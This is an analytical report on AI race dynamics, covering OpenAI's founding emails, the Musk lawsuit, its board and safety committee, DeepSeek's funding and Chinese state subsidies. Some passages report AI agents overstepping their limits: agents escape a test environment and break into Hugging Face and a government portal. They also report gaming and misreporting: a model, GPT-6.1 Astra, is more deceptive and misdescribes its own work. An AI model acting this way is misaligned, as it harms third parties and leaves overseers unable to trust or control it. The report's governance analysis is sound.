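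### The four signs

OpenAI's founders named Google as a rival. Altman's first email could be discounted as a sales pitch, because he was writing to a possible donor. Musk had less reason to exaggerate in his emails of 2016 and 2018, because he was the donor. He told the court in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

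They also changed their spending in response to that rival, most clearly with the pay rises of December 2015. The plans for more chips are harder to judge, because the Dota experiments needed them whatever Google did. But in July 2017 Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras. The only use of exclusivity is to keep the chips from competitors, since it doesn't make experiments run any faster.

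None of the released emails describes a cut to safety work. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety, and by March 2019 safety was one of the three main areas in which its roughly 100 employees worked. This is only weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the emails contain no early figures for safety staff or planned tests against which to measure a cut.

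The founders came close to showing the fourth sign, which is continuing while saying that a slower pace would be better. Brockman wrote in the same email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He also proposed growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. But neither he nor Altman wrote that the field should slow down. They seem to have thought that the way to make AGI safe was for OpenAI to lead.

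OpenAI raced as a nonprofit, for researchers from its first day and for compute from 2017. There is no good evidence that it gave up safety to do so.

### Which came first, the race or the money?

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was dismissed without a finding on whether its leaders had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

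That leaves two ways to read the emails. On one reading, OpenAI was already racing before it had investors, and it took them on when it could find no other way to pay for the race. Altman wanted to beat Google almost four years before anyone could own a share in OpenAI. Its founders then turned down a billion-dollar budget at Tesla, and a company under Musk's control, because they cared who would control AGI. In January 2018, Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit.

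Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the trial that whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead, and that this "winner take all" struggle is itself a threat to humanity. If he is right about the advantage, a nonprofit that distrusts the front-runner has a strong motive to develop AGI first, even though it can't distribute profits. Musk's lawyers had hired Russell at $5,000 an hour, and he was describing today's companies, but OpenAI's founders plainly believed something similar in 2015.

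On the other reading, OpenAI was commercial from the start. Altman offered startup-like pay in the same email in which he proposed a nonprofit. OpenAI had to hire people whom Google and Facebook could make rich, and it depended on a few wealthy donors, one of whom could threaten to stop funding it in a two-line email. In 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing time for $10 million, and at first wanted it to help promote Microsoft's cloud service in return. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand.

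Some of the founders also wanted a company for its own sake. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in September 2017 that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Notes from that year record that the two "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* that they were open to staying a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. AP reported from the trial that Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion, but that is poor evidence of what he wanted ten years earlier.

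The first reading explains more. OpenAI had to compete for researchers and chips because it had decided to build AGI before Google did. An institute that only studied how to make AI safe could have run on tens of millions of dollars a year and would not have needed 5,000 graphics processors. The early staff also accepted much less than they could have earned elsewhere, which suggests that money was not their main motive.

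The prospect of personal gain may still have affected how OpenAI raced. The ban on distributing a nonprofit's profits couldn't stop the founders from imagining a company that would pay them, and by the summer of 2017 they were negotiating over its shares. The clearest evidence against the idea that developers race because their owners want profit therefore comes from 2015 and 2016, before those talks began, when OpenAI was already raising its offers to staff to keep DeepMind from hiring them.

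The emails help much less in choosing between the multipolar trap and the market-pressure version. Musk and Altman feared what Google would do with AGI, as the trap requires, but they also had to find money and staff in a market. OpenAI began racing before its plans had outgrown its donors, which is earlier than the market-pressure version predicts. But the timing doesn't fit the trap neatly either, because OpenAI was so far behind Google that Musk thought it had no chance.

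## Has OpenAI's nonprofit board ever slowed a release?

It has, at least twice. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The public doesn't know which models these were or how long they were delayed. The committee was only formed in 2024. Before that, the directors had more formal power but sometimes heard about a release too late to use it.

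### Full control and little information

After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit kept what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control of it. The directors could overrule managers on any decision, including whether to release a model, and could dismiss the chief executive. They had to put the mission ahead of investors' profits.

However, they didn't run the company day to day. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who do the work, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of its most important duties. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" about this structure when she joined, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. But the structure worked only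 if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

Much of the evidence about what the directors knew comes from that trial, where Musk's lawyers picked witnesses who could damage Altman. No court has decided whose account is right.

OpenAI's managers launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (in her case, Twitter). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother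 of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

The board's concern didn't slow the release of ChatGPT, which managers launched without asking the directors. The directors might have approved the launch, and managers may not have thought it important enough to ask about, since they presented ChatGPT as a free research preview. Still, managers could choose a release date without the board.

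Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed's summary of the testimony. That board reviewed models before release and was separate from the board of directors. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the court about the deployment. She didn't think this model was very risky, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports.

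The review therefore didn't delay the test in India. Campbell was not a director, so we can't establish from her testimony what the board knew at the time. Skipping the review fits the third sign of racing, cutting safety work to keep up, only if Microsoft did it to get ahead of a rival such as Google. Microsoft may just have been careless.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is weaker. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked Schizer to assume this was true, and Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had no knowledge of the events. Altman said he was unaware of some of the accusations against him and that there had been "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified,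 according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. If Molo is right, Altman made the decision himself and the model came out sooner than a proper review would have allowed.

### Firing the chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and fired Altman. McCauley testified that they had "buckets of concerns" about his resistance to oversight, his lies and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. None of these concerns was about stopping a particular model.

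The board could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission, but he was back within days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and without Altman the deal looked doubtful. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its compute.

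If the staff had left, they would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, so even a board willing to let OpenAI collapse could not have slowed the field by much. That fits the multipolar trap, but the employees also had a stake in the share sale, which fits the owner-motive version.

There were reasons besides money to want Altman back. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, briefly replaced him as chief executive. She agreed with the directors that he was sometimes deceptive, and said he was "creating chaos" by telling people opposite things. But she wanted him to stay in the job and pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully, because she feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he described himself this way at the trial and criticised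 how the board had handled his removal.

McCauley and another independent director resigned after Sam Altman's return. Campbell worried that their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience". In 2024 OpenAI broke up two teams that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, including hers, and she left. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI development required massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If the board had agreed with her, it could have chosen a smaller OpenAI that needed much less from Microsoft.

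### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee, which included Altman, could only make recommendations to the full board (Carrier Management, 2024). Later that year Altman left the committee, and OpenAI made it an independent oversight body that could delay a release until its safety concerns were met, according to The Decoder. Managers still make most of the decisions. An employee group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations to managers, while the committee oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025).

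In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. The committee can halt a model "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it doesn't have to show that managers broke OpenAI's own rules. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all the board's meetings and gets the same information as its directors, which should make it harder to surprise him with a launch.

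The nonprofit gave up a good deal in return, as Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two structures makes clear:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | In safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the whole business | The choice of the company's directors, and safety and security decisions |
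| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| What the nonprofit gains if the company does well | All profits above the investors' caps | The growth of its 26% stake, and extra shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years |

The company's directors can still consider profit in decisions such as how to lobby on AI laws. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the promise of extra shares gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which could affect the committee's judgement about releases.

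Kolter said in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Six months later, under oath, he described the two formal requests and said the committee had caused delays "many other times" by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

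The committee may or may not have caused one known delay. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model about a week before its planned launch, saying the team needed more time for safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). If something goes wrong, a company can withdraw a model from its own website but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

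Not For Private Gain (2026) judged in September 2026 that OpenAI was honouring the committee's power to halt releases, but doubted that the committee could oversee the company properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that they had their own staff. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

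The assessment focuses on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this at the time. Not For Private Gain therefore listed OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that safety decisions must put the mission first. The group opposed the restructuring. Some of its doubts rest on a lack of public information, so the committee may be doing more than outsiders can see.

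Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the committee and the nonprofit board on 9 September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Even an expert committee needs employees who will bring it bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, wrote to the committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee could end up as poorly informed as the board that learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

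### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI slowed down several times in the summer of 2026. In June, the US government asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to clear access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). In August, OpenAI found it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra, and slowed its development, as its own safety rules required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

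After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

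On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes described its own work inaccurately (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

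OpenAI's managers appear to have made the decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press attributed it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers (Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called it a "seemingly unilateral" decision by OpenAI. Neither article credits the Safety and Security Committee, nor does Stanciuc. The committee may have asked awkward questions in private, or managers may have expected it to object. But if managers withdraw a model themselves, the committee has nothing to veto, so there is no good reason to count this as a third delay by the board.

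The cancellation did OpenAI some harm. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited only a month or two longer for a new model. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation, which may have slowed the company more than the cancellation did.

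OpenAI held back its best model, and even a short delay fits poorly with both simple explanations of racing. The owner-motive version predicts that OpenAI would release the model, because it was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public. The multipolar trap predicts the same, because OpenAI had a close rival in Anthropic.

Someone who blames profit for the race can reply that the delay was good business. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, and another incident could have cost far more than a month of sales. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to news about the safety of AI models. OpenAI was also short of compute, and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because of heavy use of Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on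 rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It may have had little capacity to serve another popular model.

Someone who blames competition can point out that a developer is under less pressure to race when it has a comfortable lead or expects its rivals to slow down too. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier. Altman had told staff that he was considering a joint pause with other laboratories, and he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower development. Government pressure may also have helped, since AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

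These replies are reasonable, but they make both accounts harder to test, because the accounts would have fitted a release just as well. A simpler explanation is that people at OpenAI thought the model was unsafe and had enough influence to stop its release. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 employees had signed a petition for a more careful pace. Profit and competition may push a developer to hurry without determining every release decision.

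In late November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman were still arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and they asked for rules that would bind everyone, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Their restraint and the committee's power would face a harder test if a model failed its safety tests just as a rival was about to overtake OpenAI.

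## Why did DeepSeek race before it sought profit?

DeepSeek spent three years trying to reach the frontier without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he did this mainly because he was curious about how intelligence works and wanted China to stop following other countries' technology. It is less clear that DeepSeek was racing in those years. The first good evidence that a rival caused DeepSeek to change its plans comes from 2026, just as it was taking on investors.

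### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, began in 2015 and uses computer programs to choose its trades. Fortune (2025) reports that the fund did well by exploiting the impulsive trading of ordinary Chinese investors. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan.

High-Flyer also bought far more chips than it seemed to need. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that the firm built a cluster of 1,100 graphics processors for about 200 million yuan, then one of about 10,000 for 1 billion yuan in 2021. At most five companies in China had more than 10,000 when Liang gave 于 this interview. Liang said a few chips would have been enough for trading, and compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. In another article in Fortune (2025), one of his business partners remembered him as a "very nerdy guy" who could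 not explain his vision beyond saying it would change the game. His inability to explain it makes a hidden business plan less likely.

High-Flyer may also have had a more practical motive. It had suffered losses after regulators cracked down on funds like it, and Fortune describes its turn to AGI in April 2023 as a way to align itself with China's growing focus on AI. This may explain when High-Flyer announced the turn, but it had started an AI company in 2019 and had bought its 10,000 chips long before the announcement.

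DeepSeek began in May 2023 with those chips and some of High-Flyer's engineers. Liang looked for other funders, but he told 于 that venture capitalists wanted a product quickly and a way to sell their stakes, so they were unlikely to pay for research. High-Flyer's research budget funded DeepSeek instead, and Liang said he could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that the fund gave to charity each year.

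DeepSeek could ignore investors because a very profitable business was paying its bills. OpenAI's founders had depended on a donor who could threaten to leave, but DeepSeek's donor, Liang, also ran the company. In March 2025, investors were eager to buy in, and Liang was still turning them down. He was reportedly reluctant to take money that might change DeepSeek's practice of giving its models away, according to Nover in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*.

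### Curiosity and national pride

In 2023 Liang mostly gave curiosity as his reason. He suspected that human thought might be a language process, in which case AGI could emerge from language models, and he wanted to find out. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work, because basic research earns little.

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from applications and leaving the inventing to others, and that China should now become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's best, double because of weaker model designs and double again because they used data less efficiently. DeepSeek was trying to close that gap.

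These two motives affect racing differently. A curious person might be delighted if OpenAI solved the puzzle first and published the answer, but someone who wants his country to stop following others has to catch the leader. Still, Liang's national pride was much milder than Elon Musk's fear of DeepMind. He wanted Chinese researchers to help advance the technology, and he didn't say that an American success would be a disaster. In the race model, his enmity would be fairly low.

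He also claimed to pay little attention to competitors. When the interviewer suggested that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had felt threatened by DeepSeek's prices, he replied, "Honestly, we don't really care". Founders often say this about competitors, so DeepSeek's conduct is better evidence of how much it cares about them.

### Chips, releases and a price war

High-Flyer made its large chip purchase a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, which Liang said had made it clear that AI would need a lot of compute. He started hiring for DeepSeek in late 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. Both moves followed OpenAI successes, but a rival's success is useful information as well as a threat. Researchers who learn that a bigger computer produces a better model will want a bigger computer even if they don't mind coming second.

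DeepSeek's releases are also hard to interpret. The laboratory, founded in 2023, released V2 in May 2024, became famous worldwide early in 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, and released V4 in April 2026. That was fast, but DeepSeek hasn't published its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether it moved any release because of a rival.

The launch of V2 did start a race to cut prices. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Five days later Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, cut the price of a basic model. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its best model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang told the interviewer that he was very surprised. DeepSeek's new design had made the model cheap to run, and he had just added a small margin to the cost. He believed the big companies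 were selling at a loss.

If that is true, ByteDance was reacting to a rival and DeepSeek wasn't, so a developer can start a race without taking part in it. This race was over prices, though, and a price cut doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous.

DeepSeek's prices have stayed low. By June 2026 its V4 Pro model was about 35 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the text a model writes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. But those prices may no longer be near cost. In remarks attributed to him in 2026, Liang said that DeepSeek set prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. Equipment that keeps working for years after that earns a good return, and in 2023 Liang had doubted that chips lose even 20% of their value in a year.

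DeepSeek as a whole still loses money because it does much more than sell access to its models. The Information reports that it made a net loss in the first seven months of 2026, even though its revenue of about 475 million yuan was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025.

Liang's reasons for releasing open-weight models were also only partly commercial. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead, and that researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others build on their work. He called the practice "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". It also has a business use, because the respect it earns helps with hiring. But a laboratory desperate to stay ahead of its competitors would be unlikely to give them its best model.

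### Investors without votes

In 2024 Liang said that money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was American bans on exporting advanced chips. By 2026 he needed money too. In April there was talk of DeepSeek raising at least $300 million, and by the time the round closed in June, it had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion).

Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, lists the other large investors, including the internet company Tencent with 10 billion and the battery maker CATL with 5 billion. Liang kept them from voting by requiring them to invest through a partnership he manages. The exception was the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly but supplied only 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total.

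The best evidence that a rival prompted this comes from The Information. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told its reporters that he changed his mind because of Mythos, a model Anthropic previewed in April. Anthropic said Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could cause chaos if misused.

All three sources are anonymous, and other pressures were pushing DeepSeek the same way. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites competition from ByteDance and well-funded Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot. It is also unclear whether the talks about $300 million began before or after the Mythos preview. But the sum grew about 25-fold in two months, which would be surprising if DeepSeek had only been covering its rising bills, though some of the increase may reflect investors' eagerness to invest.

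Even $7.4 billion was small next to the $65 billion Anthropic had recently raised and OpenAI's $122 billion. Semafor quotes an analyst who thought it pointless for DeepSeek to try to match American budgets because it couldn't buy the same hardware.

DeepSeek began a second funding round within weeks, then suspended it in July. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attribute the pause partly to Liang's frustration that his remarks to investors had spread online. If he had been frantic to catch Anthropic, he would probably have accepted the embarrassment. The round had resumed by late August.

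The funding round closed in October at about 105.5 billion yuan, after DeepSeek had twice raised its target. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), the money was meant for compute, training and hiring, and DeepSeek is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its state-backed investors' individual stakes look small. Based on company records reported by Yicai Global, China Mobile, one of the largest contributors, appears to hold about 1.3% of DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not published the terms, so outsiders don't know whether these investors can vote.

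TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek may list its shares in Shanghai. A listing would bring in still more shareholders.

### What Liang told investors

The remarks that annoyed Liang came from a four-hour meeting held during the first round. A transcript began to circulate in July, and several publications have printed edited versions. Liang hasn't confirmed it, and Bloomberg couldn't verify it. His reported anger suggests that much of it is genuine, but the details are unreliable. For example, in one passage he gives three different estimates of how far China lags behind America (six to twelve months, twelve to eighteen months, and two years).

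In the transcript, Liang says that his first priority is to improve DeepSeek's chances of building AGI, and that its share of the profits can wait. In the version in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026), he says he could double his prices and customers would use almost as much. An owner who wanted as much money as possible would raise them. He is happy to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot improve their models. His staff rarely work overtime, because he thinks people can't do research under pressure.

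Liang was speaking to investors, and some of this restraint is also a business strategy. He argues that "those who take more will be defeated by those who take less". When an investor asked how he would balance research against the demands of the stock market, he said DeepSeek could do both. Unlike Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, DeepSeek had to make money: "we are, after all, a company", he said in the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian business.

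OpenAI also turned to investors when its plans outgrew its funding, but in 2019 its nonprofit board kept the power to dismiss its chief executive. DeepSeek's terms protect Liang from his investors but give no one a similar power over him. The June investors have less leverage over Liang than Microsoft had over OpenAI's board, but they also couldn't stop him if he decided to race.

### How much of this was racing?

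Liang treats America's whole AI industry as the rival to catch, and he seems relaxed about his Chinese competitors. In the transcript he says that DeepSeek works with a twentieth of America's compute, and that he wants to cut the lag to six months or even three.

The June fundraising is the only good evidence that DeepSeek changed its spending because of a rival. Liang wants to buy as many chips as he can at a reasonable price, but he would probably want them even without rivals. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese chip industry, which has little to do with winning quickly.

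Nobody outside DeepSeek can say whether it cut safety work to keep up, because there is no public record of whether its staff dropped any planned tests, and outside tests of its finished models can't settle the question. In 2024 its mission statement mentioned curiosity but not safety, and ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. This is some evidence of Liang's priorities, but a pitch to investors is a poor guide to what engineers do before a release.

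Liang also doesn't say that a slower pace would be better. He hopes that AI will soon learn continually and then develop its own successors, and he wants DeepSeek's next model to speed up work on the one after it. He may want to move fast without feeling that rivals force him to.

DeepSeek's early years are a weak test of the multipolar trap. Until 2026 it chased the frontier without clearly reacting to anyone, but it was well behind, and Liang didn't seem to mind much who won.

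The events of 2026 are more informative because, if The Information's sources are right, Liang responded to Anthropic before he had any outside investors to satisfy. The owner-motive version would then depend on Liang's own desire for profit. His fortune has since more than doubled to $36 billion by Bloomberg's estimate, but he had owned DeepSeek for three years while keeping its prices low and turning investors away, so a sudden desire for profit is a poor explanation. The market-pressure version fits better, because Liang could pay for DeepSeek's research alone until staying near the frontier cost more than he was able or willing to spend. Even then, he supplied 40% of the first funding round.

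## Does Chinese government money speed up model building?

Government money has certainly increased the number of Chinese AI developers and data centres. It probably did much less to speed up the development of China's best models, because most of those came from private companies that got little government money until recently.

### The hundred model war

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, dozens of Chinese companies were building large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Around March 2023, Chinese entrepreneurs began calling this rush the "hundred model war", according to Colville's *Hundred Model War*. They expected ruthless competition that only a few strong models would survive. State media adopted the phrase to present the rush as good news about Chinese innovation.

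In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang counts at least 130 such models in China by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total. Their builders included large internet companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, start-ups such as Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and MiniMax, and dozens of smaller firms with nearly identical products. A year later China had more than 300 models, but government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

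In 2024, 144 companies registered with China's internet regulator to develop models, but after DeepSeek's success only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* Most of the others were adapting existing models, typically DeepSeek's.

Some had entered mainly for appearances. One entrepreneur described the reasoning as "if I don't do it, it will look like I'm not very active".

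### Why every city wants its own AI industry

The central government names AI as a priority and leaves much of the detail to provinces and cities. Local officials win promotion by producing visible results in priority industries, and they usually change posts every three to five years. An official can therefore cite a new data centre at the next review, and if it is still half empty years later, a successor usually has to deal with it.

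Suppose ten cities are each considering building a data centre, and the country has enough customers to fill four. Every new centre takes customers from the others, but the city that builds it doesn't bear their losses. Each mayor would rather have a half-empty data centre than none, so all ten cities build one.

The rules for public money make this worse. Local investment funds usually have to invest within their own area, so a poor province may end up backing a weak local company, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026). In January 2025, the central government set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the fund later took a small stake in DeepSeek. National money can add to the pressure, because provinces usually have to commit money of their own to get a share of it, according to American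 Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Their officials then need results to justify the spending.

Cheng (2025) found that local governments mostly use money to get companies to follow national aims, and rely less on orders than outsiders often assume.

### Vouchers and free flats

The best-known subsidy is the compute voucher, with which a city pays part of a company's bill for renting chips in a data centre. At least 17 city governments had promised vouchers by 2024, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, which cites the Financial Times. Cities bid against each other on the terms, which American Affairs gives as follows:

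| City | Share of the computing bill that the city pays |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% for Chinese-made computing power, 30% for foreign |
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established companies, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60%, with single vouchers worth as much as $1.1 million |

Many cities also issue model vouchers, which help businesses pay to use models that others have trained. The vouchers bring developers more customers but don't pay for training. Hangzhou gives a developer 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

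Cities also compete for people. Zhuhai offers recent graduates a year of free housing, then 70% off rent in the second year and 50% off in the third, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Shenzhen gives its most sought-after recruits between 1.6 million and 3 million yuan each. Shanghai has offered new AI research institutions up to 500 million yuan, but its high costs still push start-ups towards Hangzhou, a government adviser told AI News.

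A voucher covers a much larger share of a small project's costs than of a large one's. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to train its R1 model, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German research institute MERICS. If a start-up rented that many chips at $2 an hour each and its city paid half the bill up to a limit of $200,000, the subsidy would run out after about four days of continuous use.

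1. The chips cost 2,048 × $2 × 24, or about $98,000 a day.
2. The voucher runs out when the bill reaches $400,000, after about four days.
3. A two-month training run costs about $5.9 million, so the city has paid about 3% of it. Even Hangzhou's largest voucher would cover only about 19%.

This leaves out salaries and failed experiments. A company adapting an existing model on 64 chips would pay only about $3,100 a day, so the same voucher would last more than four months. The Foreign Policy Research Institute likewise concludes that vouchers can support small, specialised models but not the training of large general ones.

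Vouchers also don't increase the supply of chips. American export rules had made Nvidia's best processors scarce in China, and large companies such as Alibaba were keeping theirs for themselves and their main customers. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models* said vouchers would help with cost but "will not help with the scarcity of the resources". When the supply is fixed, a subsidy mostly changes who gets the chips, and it may raise the price of renting them.

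### The larger investment funds

Much larger sums go through government guidance funds. The state puts in the first money and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose the companies. By Wang's figures, these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) across all industries by the end of 2024. Nearly a quarter of what they invested between 2000 and 2023 went to companies related to AI. Commitments overstate spending, though. DiPippo and colleagues put the total at more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025, of which the funds had invested only about half.

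Chips get more of this money than models do. The state's main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024 alone, nearly six times the size of the national AI fund. MERICS found in 2025 that model developers benefited from a supportive environment but got much less direct help. Better Chinese chips could still speed up model building later.

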